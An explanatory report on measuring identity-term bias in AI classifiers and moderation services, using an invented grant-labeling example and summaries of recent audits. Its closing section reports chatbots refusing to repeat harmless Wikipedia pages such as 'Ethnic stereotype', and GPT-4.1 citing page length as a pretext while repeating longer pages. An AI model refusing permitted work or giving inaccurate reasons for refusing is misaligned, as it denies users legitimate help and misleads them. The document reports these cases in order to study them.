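Knowing who wrote a post does not always lead people to agree on its label. Chance and colleagues recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and women researchers in AI. Even when the annotators assumed that a member of the relevant group had written a post, they agreed little about whether a moderation system should report it. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.20, depending on the slur, while a score of 0.80 is usually considered high.

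Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One reader took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same facts. A trans interviewee did not use the f-word because they considered it a word reclaimed by cisgender gay men, and so not theirs to use. A prompt that describes the author only as "LGBTQ" would leave out that distinction.

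Chance and colleagues treat such disagreement as a real feature of reclaimed language, though their method may have increased it, because they gave annotators definitions but no training and some posts used the words in unrelated senses. Dorn and colleagues gave annotators a long list of criteria for harm, and the agreement score was 0.80 on posts supposedly by members. The two studies used different posts and different statistics, so the comparison is only suggestive. Ferrando and colleagues asked annotators the same question in three languages and got agreement scores of 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English.

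This also affects how to read the low scores in Chance and Chang's audit, since a majority label can come from a four-to-two vote. A model whose label matches the two minority votes makes a different kind of mistake from one whose label differs from all six. Researchers should keep the individual votes and report results separately for posts on which the annotators largely agreed.

### A summary or the full application

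Grant applications, unlike posts, may run to dozens of pages, most of them irrelevant to the label. Fox gave ChatGPT only short descriptions, but with the question he asked, supplying the full applications could have made the labels worse.

Suppose one page in twenty contains a phrase that someone could connect with DEI, such as "underserved students", and that these phrases are scattered at random. A one-page summary then has a 5% chance of containing one, and a 20-page application has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a single phrase is enough for a "Yes", longer documents will produce more false positives.

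The full application is more useful when the codebook labels projects by their main activities. The short description left the workshops on race and nursing unclear, but the schedule would probably settle the label, and the budget would show whether the workshops are most of the project or a small part. A designer can give the model those sections and leave out standard passages that the agency requires in every application.

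An agency could test this on its own files. Careful judges would read perhaps 200 full applications and label them under the codebook. The agency would then run the same prompt on the summary, on the work plan and budget, and on the full application, and compare false positive rates and recall. The judges must read the full applications because, if they read only summaries, they would lack the same facts as a model given only summaries.

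### What more context costs

Information about a speaker is often private, and a platform has a reason to collect it if its moderation system needs it. Guessing the information instead did not improve classification in one study. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) had a language model judge from users' posts and biographies whether they appeared to belong to or support the LGBTQ community, then used these guesses to train a classifier. The classifier's F1 was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler classifier that used the same biographies without the guesses. Neither difference was statistically significant.

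Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that guessing users' identities poses risks to privacy and consent, and could stereotype or misclassify people. They used the guesses only in training and published no results about individual users. Chance and colleagues reject predicting identities to improve hate speech detection because, they argue, it supports surveillance. Tedeschini and Fasulo's guesses also brought no measurable gain, so there is little benefit to weigh against that objection.

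If a system is more lenient when a profile claims group membership, people who want to post abuse also have a reason to lie about who they are. Even true membership doesn't guarantee that a post is harmless. Dorn and colleagues' annotators judged nearly one in six posts harmful even if a member wrote them.

The cost of extra context depends mainly on whether a model or a person reads it. Longer inputs make a model more expensive to run, but people's time usually costs more. If a full application takes 40 minutes to read, one person would need about 775 hours, or 19 working weeks, to read the applications for all 1,162 projects that Fox submitted to ChatGPT. Reading only the applications whose summaries are insufficient would take far less time.

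### When a text is too short to classify

Whatever its length, a text gives too little context when it leaves out a fact that could plausibly go either way and would change the label. The one-sentence description of the history of Black nurses is enough under a codebook that excludes research, but a long post full of slurs may not be enough if the label depends on who wrote it.

To apply the rule, a designer lists the facts the codebook depends on and checks which of them are in the text. For each missing fact, the designer labels the text under every plausible answer. The designer keeps the label if it is the same each time, and otherwise marks the text "Unclear" until someone supplies the fact.

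Chance and colleagues' annotators judged each post twice, once for each kind of author. When they considered a post derogatory, their decision to report it tended not to depend on the kind of author, although the sample was too small for statistical significance. A platform could classify such posts without knowing the author's identity.

A model can run the same check if the prompt states one assumption at a time. This is safer than relying on the model to detect missing context, but a designer should first compare the model's answers with human labels, because telling older models the author's group had erratic effects. Dencker and colleagues' human coders used "unclassifiable" for about 6% of hate speech labels, so an "Unclear" option need not give reviewers too many cases to handle. If people who have all the relevant facts still disagree, the text is contested, and more context will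 not settle the label.

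## Testing whether identity terms change the label

A good codebook and the right context should reduce wrong flags, but an agency must test the labels to know whether they do. To test them, the agency draws a sample, obtains reference labels, splits the sample by whether each text mentions a group, compares error rates, swaps identity terms, and repeats the runs to see how much the labels vary by chance.

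Suppose an agency has asked a chatbot which of its several thousand grants promote a DEI policy, and now wants to know whether identity terms affected the chatbot's answers. All figures for this agency are invented.

### A sample with reference labels

The agency draws 1,000 grant descriptions at random from all those it gave the chatbot, flagged or not. A sample of flagged grants alone would not give the false positive rate.

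Careful judges then apply the codebook to each description without seeing the chatbot's answer, which might sway them. They put 50 grants in the category. The chatbot flagged 48 of these and 193 of the other 950.

- Accuracy = (48 + 757) / 1,000 = 80.5%
- Recall = 48 / 50 = 96%
- Precision = 48 / 241, or about 20%
- False positive rate = 193 / 950, or about 20%

An accuracy of 80.5% may sound acceptable, but four out of five flags are wrong, and flagging nothing would have scored 95%.

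### Comparing error rates

Next, the agency marks which descriptions mention a group. People do this better than a word list. Paid raters marked the identities mentioned in 450,000 online comments for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, and they could include references such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for identity terms would miss.

| | Mentions a group | Mentions no group |
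|---|---|---|
| Grants in the category | 40 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged | 39 | 9 |
| Grants outside the category | 300 | 650 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 | 13 |
| Recall | 97.5% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 2% |
| Precision | 18% | 41% |

The chatbot wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless grants that mention a group and 2% of the others. The margins of error are about 5.5 and 1 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. But the difference in recall means very little, because only ten grants in the category mention no group, and one more correct flag would have raised their recall from 90% to 100%. The same problem arises if the agency looks at one group at a time and finds only a dozen grants about it.

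The gap in false positive rates does not prove that identity terms caused the flags. Grants that mention a group may also more often discuss civil rights or use words such as "underserved", and the chatbot may be flagging them for that instead. The burden on grant holders is the same either way, but the agency needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

A false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts are in the sample. Suppose the sample had included another 300 grants that mention a group only in passing, and the chatbot had flagged none of them. The rate would have been 30%, even though the chatbot treated the original 300 the same way. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) raises a similar objection to comparing false positive rates between groups of criminal defendants whose risks are distributed differently. The agency can reduce this problem by comparing similar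 projects, for example histories that mention a group and histories that don't.

The reference labels also reflect the views of the people who made them. Suppose the judges had believed that any project about a group promotes DEI, and had therefore put all 300 disputed grants in that category. The chatbot's labels would be the same, but 228 of its 241 flags would count as correct, raising its precision from 20% to 95% and its accuracy to 86.5%.

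*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) suggests interpreting accuracy as agreement with human annotators, who can be wrong. Because what counts as DEI is so contested, the agency should recruit judges who disagree about where the category ends and report the error rates under each set of labels.

### Swapping the identity term

To test whether an identity term affects the label, the agency can change only that term and check whether the label changes. This method is called counterfactual substitution. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) applied it to a toxicity classifier, which gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

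They summarize such differences as the counterfactual token fairness gap. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for a text x, from 0 to 1, and let x′ be the same text with a different identity term. The gap for one text is:

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the substitutions x′

The gap for a collection of texts is the average gap across those that contain a term to swap. For short, non-toxic comments from an internet forum, Garg and colleagues' classifier had a gap of 0.14, meaning that swapping the term changed its score by an average of 14 percentage points. If a chatbot answers only "Yes" or "No", f(x) is 1 or 0, and the gap is the share of swaps that change the label.

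The agency takes its 300 harmless grants that mention a group and swaps each group for another, so that a history of Black nurses becomes a history of Polish nurses. The label changes for 12 grants, a gap of 0.04. This swap can't show whether the chatbot flags grants for mentioning any group at all, so the agency also deletes the term, leaving a history of nurses. The chatbot then no longer flags 126 of the 180 grants it had wrongly flagged. The identity term caused those 126 flags, and the other 54 need another explanation.

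A classifier can score a sentence the same whichever identity term it contains and still wrongly flag it. Garg and colleagues built a version of their classifier that replaced every listed identity term with a single placeholder, so the gap in scores between those terms was zero by design. It gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a 61% chance of being toxic, so it would wrongly flag both at the usual cut-off of 50%.

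A classifier can also have equal error rates across groups and still fail the swap test. Suppose every grant about Black history in a sample concerns nurses, and every grant about Polish history concerns miners. The classifier could label all of these grants correctly but wrongly flag one about the history of Black miners, which the sample does not include.

The gap ignores the direction of a change, so it cannot identify which group the classifier treats worse. Wang and Song use a measure that can, the excess error for each group over their shared sentence templates:

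excess error for group g = average over templates of (error for g − average error for the other groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct label as 0. A positive result means that the classifier makes more mistakes about that group than about the others in otherwise identical sentences. Calculating the measure separately for hateful and harmless templates shows whether the group gets too little protection or too many wrong flags. Unlike the gap, it requires reference labels.

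### When the label should change

Some swaps change the correct label. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals, as in "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a good classifier should score them differently. The same can happen with grants. Under a codebook that covers programs for groups that have been excluded, a campaign to set hiring targets for Black nurses belongs in the category, but the same campaign for Dutch nurses may not. A test that counted different labels as an error would then penalize the chatbot for following the codebook.

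Garg and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by focusing on swaps in non-toxic comments. They reasoned that a harmless comment will usually stay harmless whichever group it names, while a toxic one may depend on a stereotype about one group. When they trained a classifier to give nearly the same score whatever the group, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that swapping the group should change the label.

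For the same reason, the agency swapped terms only in grants that the judges had placed outside the category. Even then, a swap can change the correct label, because a harmless text about "black power" may not stay harmless when it becomes "white power". Judges should therefore check the swapped texts too, and use the codebook to decide whether the label should stay the same.

Other swaps produce nonsense. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, generated thousands of Dutch sentences by swapping terms for social groups. One method changed "speak Dutch" to "speak Latina". Another was supposed to keep only sentences that a language model rated at least as likely as the original, but it still produced "coming out as young" from "coming out as female". If a chatbot's label changes for such a sentence, the odd wording may be the cause.

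Longer texts are harder to change convincingly because they contain several clues to the same group. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) notes that earlier methods had been validated on short texts or texts with one identity term, and proposes changing several terms together. A description of a project about Black nurses may also mention segregated wards and a historically Black college. Replacing only the first "Black" leaves those clues in place, but replacing all of them makes the text describe a different project. Some texts, such as an account of the Colfax Massacre, can't be changed to refer to another group without becoming false.

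### Repeating the runs

A chatbot may label the same text differently the second time, so the agency needs to know how often labels change when the text stays the same. It runs its 300 unaltered descriptions again in fresh conversations, and 11 labels change. The 12 changes after swapping one group for another could therefore be random variation, but the 126 changes after deletion are too many to explain that way.

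Much of this variation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token. In *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025), setting the temperature to zero kept five models' overall scores very stable over five runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.008. But a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical labels. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) coded survey answers twice with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, and only one of three models gave the same labels both times.

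Individual labels can also change while the overall score stays stable. When *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* tested DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking at temperatures from 0 to 1, the model's accuracy improved modestly, while agreement between runs stayed around 0.77 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical labels. A researcher estimating the share of DEI grants may be able to ignore changes that cancel out, but they matter to a grant holder whose funding depends on one label.

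Repeated runs can help identify doubtful cases. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes classifying each passage from police incident logs five times at a temperature of 0.7. If the model strongly favors one label, moderate randomness should not change the result, while a passage near the boundary between labels will get different labels on different runs.

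But unstable labels don't reliably show which texts people find ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* ran seven open models ten times on the same texts. For four of the models, labels were about as unstable on texts where the human coders agreed as on texts where they disagreed.

The agency should also record the date, model version, prompt, settings and raw answers for each run, so that others can reproduce the test. Fang and colleagues recommend keeping such logs.

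### When the classifier gives a score

Some classifiers give each text a score, and the user chooses the cut-off for a flag. Error rates describe the classifier at only one cut-off, while the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) covers all cut-offs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the category gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside it. An AUC of 1 means that every text in the category scores higher than every text outside it, and chance would produce 0.5.

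*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* defines three metrics for detecting bias. Among texts that do not mention group g, let D⁺ be those in the category and D⁻ those outside it. Let Dg⁺ and Dg⁻ be the corresponding sets of texts that do mention g.

| Measure | Texts compared | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | AUC(Dg⁻ + Dg⁺) | The classifier confuses harmless and offending texts about the group. |
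| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | AUC(D⁺ + Dg⁻) | Harmless texts about the group score too high, which leads to false positives. |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | AUC(D⁻ + Dg⁺) | Offending texts about the group score too low, which leads to missed cases. |

On artificial test sentences containing the word "homosexual", the first version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, so it nearly always scored toxic sentences higher than harmless ones. But its BPSN AUC, which compares harmless sentences containing the word with toxic sentences that don't, was only 0.43. In those comparisons, the harmless sentence got the higher score more often than not. A single cut-off for all sentences would therefore wrongly flag many harmless sentences containing the word.

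These measures add nothing to the error rates if a chatbot answers only "Yes" or "No". *An empirical evaluation of imbalanced data strategies* (2018) gives AUC as an average over every pair of one text from the category and one from outside it. If only two scores are possible and a tie counts as half, this average is (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2. For the agency's grants, the subgroup AUC is 0.69, the BPSN AUC is 0.65 and the BNSP AUC is 0.98. The low BPSN and high BNSP values correctly indicate that the problem is false positives, but the table of error rates already shows this more plainly.

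The three measures become useful if the agency can get a numeric score instead of only a "Yes" or "No". Some services report the probability of the "Yes" token. Otherwise, the agency can run each description ten times and use the share of "Yes" answers, although this gives only eleven possible scores. It can also ask the chatbot to state its confidence, but the chatbot may report high confidence in a wrong answer.

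Measuring a difference in AUC between groups can take thousands of queries. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, propose choosing the most informative texts instead of sampling at random. At each step, they fit two stand-in models to the classifier's answers so far, one that makes the group difference as large as possible while still fitting those answers and one that makes it as small as possible. They then query the texts on which the two models' predictions differ most. In a hate speech classifier with a bias they had planted, this method needed 144 queries to estimate the difference to within 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. The method doesn't reduce the judges' work, because it assumes that every text in the pool already has a reference label.

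### Functional tests

Error rates do not tell the agency what kind of harmless text the chatbot gets wrong. A functional test checks one ability at a time, using short texts written so that the correct label is clear. The agency could write a set of them from its codebook:

| Ability | Invented description | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize research on a group | "We will write a history of Black nurses in Chicago." | Exclude |
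| Recognize research on a DEI policy | "We will study why hospitals set hiring targets for Black nurses." | Exclude |
| Recognize opposition to a DEI policy | "We will persuade hospitals to drop hiring targets for Black nurses." | Exclude |
| Recognize an unrelated meaning | "We will catalog a diverse collection of Roman coins." | Exclude |
| Recognize a DEI policy | "We will persuade hospitals to set hiring targets for Black nurses." | Include |
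| Recognize a DEI policy without an identity term | "We will help hospitals recruit nurses from groups they used to turn away." | Include |

With twenty descriptions of each kind, the agency could see whether the chatbot fails on all research about a group or only on research about DEI policies. Some of the descriptions must belong in the category, because otherwise a chatbot that always answered "Exclude" would pass.

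HateCheck is the best-known set of this kind for hate speech. Röttger and colleagues chose its 29 tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover hateful content, such as threats, slurs and hate phrased as a question. The other 11 cover harmless content that resembles it, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Most of the 3,728 sentences come from templates that name seven groups in turn. Five annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and all others from the same template.

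Scoring each type of sentence separately can reveal a problem that an average would hide. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3, now an old model, misclassified 8% of HateCheck's neutral statements about groups and 94% of its sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. Testing only the neutral statements would have made the model seem fairly safe.

Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. They also left out humor and other content people disagree about, so that every label would be clear. An agency that did the same would have to omit projects like the Colfax documentary, so even a perfect score would not show how the model labels the grants most in dispute.

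Templates also produce unnatural sentences. The average HateCheck sentence has about nine words, far fewer than a typical grant description. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* found more bias in Perspective on real comments than on simple artificial sentences, although the groups with the worst results were much the same in both.

The wording of a template also affects the results. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took five templates from a later version of Dixon and colleagues' test sentences and reworded them in 43 ways that kept the meaning, for example by changing "is" to "can be described as". For one trained toxicity classifier, the rewording lowered the total difference in false positive rates between identity terms by 25% and raised the total difference in false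 negative rates by 127%. An agency should therefore write each functional test in several ways and report the range of results.

Language models can write more varied test sentences. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write them and a second model to check them. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, using both translated templates and sentences written by a language model. Native speakers rated the model's sentences as less natural than the templates in all four languages. Indonesian speakers judged that fewer than half of the sentences they checked tested the intended ability. People therefore need to check machine-written tests before using them.

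### Equal error rates or equal precision

The agency might want the chatbot to be equally reliable for grants that mention a group and grants that don't. "Equally reliable" can mean equal error rates or equal precision, and the chatbot usually cannot have both.

Suppose the agency improves its prompt until the chatbot has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% on both sets of grants. Among those that mention a group, the chatbot correctly flags 36 of 40 and wrongly flags 6 of 300, for a precision of 86%. Among the rest, it correctly flags 9 of 10 and wrongly flags 13 of 650, for a precision of 41%. The precision differs because the base rates differ. About 12% of the grants that mention a group belong in the category, compared with 1.5% of the rest.

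To raise the lower precision to 86% without losing recall, the model could wrongly flag only one or two of the 650 grants, a false positive rate of about 0.2%. Harmless grants that mention a group would then be flagged at almost nine times that rate.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this conflict. With p as the base rate, it can be written as:

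false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If precision and recall are the same for two groups but p, the share of actual positives, differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the classifier produces no false positives. Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings could be true because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

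*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores. If a score of 70% means a 70% chance of reoffending in every group, the average score of people who reoffend and the average score of people who don't can both be equal across groups only if every group reoffends at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

Two papers describe partial ways around the conflict. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that precision and recall can both be equal across groups if the false positive rates differ. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a tool's scores can keep the same meaning for every group while its yes/no decisions have equal error rates, if the designer enforces the two requirements separately. The second approach doesn't help with a chatbot that gives only a yes/no label.

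The agency therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters more. If a flag can make someone lose a grant, the case for equal false positive rates is strong, because they give holders of harmless grants the same risk of a wrong flag. But equality alone is not enough, since the agency could achieve it by wrongly flagging 60% of the grants that mention no group.

Different base rates do not justify the chatbot's original results either. Its precision was 41% for grants that mention no group. At the same precision for grants that mention a group, its 39 correct flags would have come with about 56 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 19%, but it wrongly flagged 180 of these grants.

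## What audits of current models and moderation services found

In 2025 and 2026, several research teams published tests of this kind on commercial systems in use. They found that the systems flagged harmless text for naming a group and missed hateful text, and often the same system did both. The audits measured hate labels or refusals, not topic labels such as DEI.

### Wrong flags and missed hate in moderation services

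A website can screen its users' comments by sending them to a commercial moderation service, which scores each one for categories such as hate or violence. The website usually decides how high a score must be for a comment to be flagged.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. They used four research collections, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table covers three of them. Civil Comments contains long comments by real people, HateXplain contains short posts in which the hate is mostly open, and ToxiGen contains machine-written statements that often demean a group without using slurs. Each cell gives the share of harmless texts the service flagged, followed by the share of hateful texts it missed.

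| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

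(The last figure for OpenAI is doubtful. Its published accuracy on ToxiGen, 70.3%, implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts.)

Google's service flagged most of the harmless comments in Civil Comments and missed almost none of the hateful ones. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones, but it wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. Whether a service seems too strict or too lenient therefore depends on the texts it is tested on.

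Results for single groups could be much worse than these averages. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the statements were hateful, so the service wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues swapped terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding majority to test whether the group names themselves raised the scores. Most minority terms raised the score, and the effect was larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Terms for Latino people usually scored lower than terms for white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test.

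The researchers also read 928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses, using estimates of how much each word had contributed to the score. In 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of each service's wrong flags, the sentence was neutral and an identity term seemed to be the only trigger. Among the misses, about a fifth to a quarter were hateful statements that only implied their point, and words such as "lucky" and "brave" had often lowered the score. A service that relies on group names can make both kinds of error, flagging harmless text that names a group and missing hateful text that doesn't.

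Some of these errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. The readers judged that 2% to 13% of the flags counted as wrong, depending on the service, were on text that was actually hateful.

The OpenAI figures also come from a model that the company has since replaced. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* lists it as deprecated and compares it with its successor on the same machine-written texts. Both had an F1 score of 0.838, and the successor's accuracy was slightly higher, at 84.6% against 83.2%.

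### One sentence, seven scores

The choice of system can matter as much as the text. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated 958,500 hateful sentences. Each combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, and most also included a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group appeared with the same phrases. The groups included racial and sexual minorities, but also Christians, "woke people" and opponents of vaccines.

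Seven systems scored the sentences: Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and the French AI company Mistral, and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The average score ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service.

| Target of the sentences | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asians | 0.627 (Perspective) | 0.999 (Mistral moderation) |
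| Christians | 0.588 (GPT-4o and Perspective) | 0.970 (Mistral moderation) |
| "Woke people" | 0.417 (OpenAI moderation) | 0.943 (Mistral moderation) |

Across all seven systems, sentences about sexual orientation scored 0.82 on average and those about race 0.79, compared with 0.74 for religion and 0.56 for political ideology. Whether this difference is bias depends on the definition. Many hate speech rules protect race and religion but not political opinion, so a system that follows them should score an attack on "woke people" lower than an attack on a racial or religious group.

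The gaps between systems may be smaller in practice than they look, because the scores are not on a common scale. The moderation services report their confidence that a text breaks a rule, Perspective reports toxicity, and the general-purpose models rated the sentences when asked to. Fasching and Lelkes inferred different cut-offs for flagging a text, about 0.40 for OpenAI's service and about 0.63 for Mistral's, so even OpenAI's average of 0.417 for "woke people" is just above its cut-off.

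The score at which the general-purpose models labeled a sentence "hate" also varied with the group it was about. Mistral Large began using the label at about 0.4 for sentences about Christians or "woke people" and about 0.5 for sentences about Asians, so an attack on Christians could be labeled hate at a lower score than an attack on Asians.

Fasching and Lelkes also tested friendly sentences. Most systems gave those without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored friendly sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99. Fasching and Lelkes count this as a false positive, though many people would consider praise for the Klan hateful.

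Systems disagreed most about sentences that praised a group but used a slur for it. When the slur referred to Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. When it referred to white people, the highest and lowest scores were 0.955 apart.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest for the general-purpose models, because Anthropic has retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet and newer generations have overtaken the other three. The figures also don't come from real posts, in which hate is often less direct.

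### Recent models compared with human raters

Models released in 2026 still call comments hateful more readily than most people do. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on social media comments that more than 11,000 people had rated. Raters answer ten questions about each comment, such as whether it insults, dehumanizes or calls for violence against a group. The last is whether the comment contains hate speech.

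A plain comparison of averages would mix up harsh comments, easily triggered questions and strict raters. Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, separates them. For each pair of neighboring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", it models the odds that a rater picks the more hateful one:

log odds = θ − δ − α − τ

θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hateful a comment must be to register on the question, α is the rater's reluctance to call things hateful, and τ is the extra amount needed for a particular answer. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed θ and δ at the values they had estimated from human ratings, then estimated α for each model.

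All nine models were less reluctant than the median human rater to pick the more hateful of two answers. GPT-5.4 was the closest to human raters, with an α of −0.18, while the open model GPT-OSS 120B had an α of −0.76. GPT-OSS's odds of picking the more hateful answer were therefore about 1.8 times those of GPT-5.4 (e^0.58 ≈ 1.8). In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more reluctant. Both comparisons used only 70 comments, though each had more than 200 human ratings.

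The models were especially likely to flag comments for hate speech, but often less likely than expected to flag them for dehumanization, violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of human raters and 11% of the models reported a call for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol read the comments with the largest disagreements and concluded that models tend to label any negative language near a group's name as hate speech. They suspect that safety training causes this, but did not test it.

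The order of the questions also affected some models' answers. Moving the questions about genocide and violence ahead of the milder ones cut GPT-OSS's odds of picking a more hateful answer by almost half. The effect of order was statistically significant only in the four least capable models.

### Which groups models treat more strictly

Sachdeva and Boudol then used 5,990 comments to check whether each model's strictness in identifying hate depended on the group that a comment targeted. It did in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models were stricter with comments about Muslims than they were overall, and most were stricter with comments about Jewish people. They were generally less strict with comments about gay people. With comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally less strict and the less capable ones stricter.

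These results measure departures from human ratings, which may themselves be biased. They also don't give a false positive rate, because the comments range from supportive to extremely hateful.

Hartmann and colleagues found that the word "gay" raised scores more than most terms, mainly in harmless sentences, whereas Sachdeva and Boudol found that newer models tended to miss hate in comments about gay people. These findings may be compatible, because a system can wrongly flag "I am gay" and still fail to flag a hostile comment. The two studies also tested different models, so they cannot show whether the older bias has gone away.

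The evidence is clearer that some current models under-protect women. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash by changing only the group named in each sentence. Swapping the group changed the label in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4, but only 0.9% for MiniMax. Hy4 and DeepSeek missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups. DeepSeek did not count "I really am just going to murder that woman" as hate speech, on the grounds that it threatened an individual, but it flagged the same threat against a member of any other group.

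Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition's omission of immigration status had a clearer effect. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanations for the new answers mentioned that immigrants were not on the list.

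There is less evidence about majority groups. HateCheck's seven groups do not include men, white people or Christians, so Wang and Song could not compare a minority with its majority counterpart. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* allows a rough comparison because it checked GPT-5-mini's labels against human ones for 34 groups. The F1 score was 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.92 for those about men, compared with 0.76 for texts about Black people and 0.75 for those about Asians. GPT-5-mini's labels therefore matched human ones more closely for these two majority groups, though F1 scores do not show whether the errors were wrong flags or misses. Even together with the lower cut-off for Christians in Mistral Large, this is too little evidence to support a general claim that models favor minorities or majorities.

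### Changes that nobody announced

An audit describes a system as it was when researchers tested it. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results. Chatbots can change faster, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for tracking them.

Researchers asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics, going through the full set about every two weeks. They also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation service each week. Between July and September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, DeepSeek about 2.6% and GPT-4.1 3.9%. The moderation service flagged 2.4%, mostly for violence. One of the flagged texts described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

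Refusing to repeat a page differs from labeling it as hate, but some refusals involved the same confusion between mentioning an idea and promoting it. GPT-5 refused to repeat the page "Ethnic stereotype" because it contained "derogatory stereotypes about protected groups". Other refusals may have had little to do with the topic. GPT-4.1 cited page length in about 70% of its refusals, although it repeated many longer pages.

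Some refusal rates changed without any announcement. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages on abortion, which raised its refusal rate in that category from 0% to 20%. Dai and colleagues point to news events at the time, including a Texas bill on abortion medication, but acknowledge that any link is speculation.

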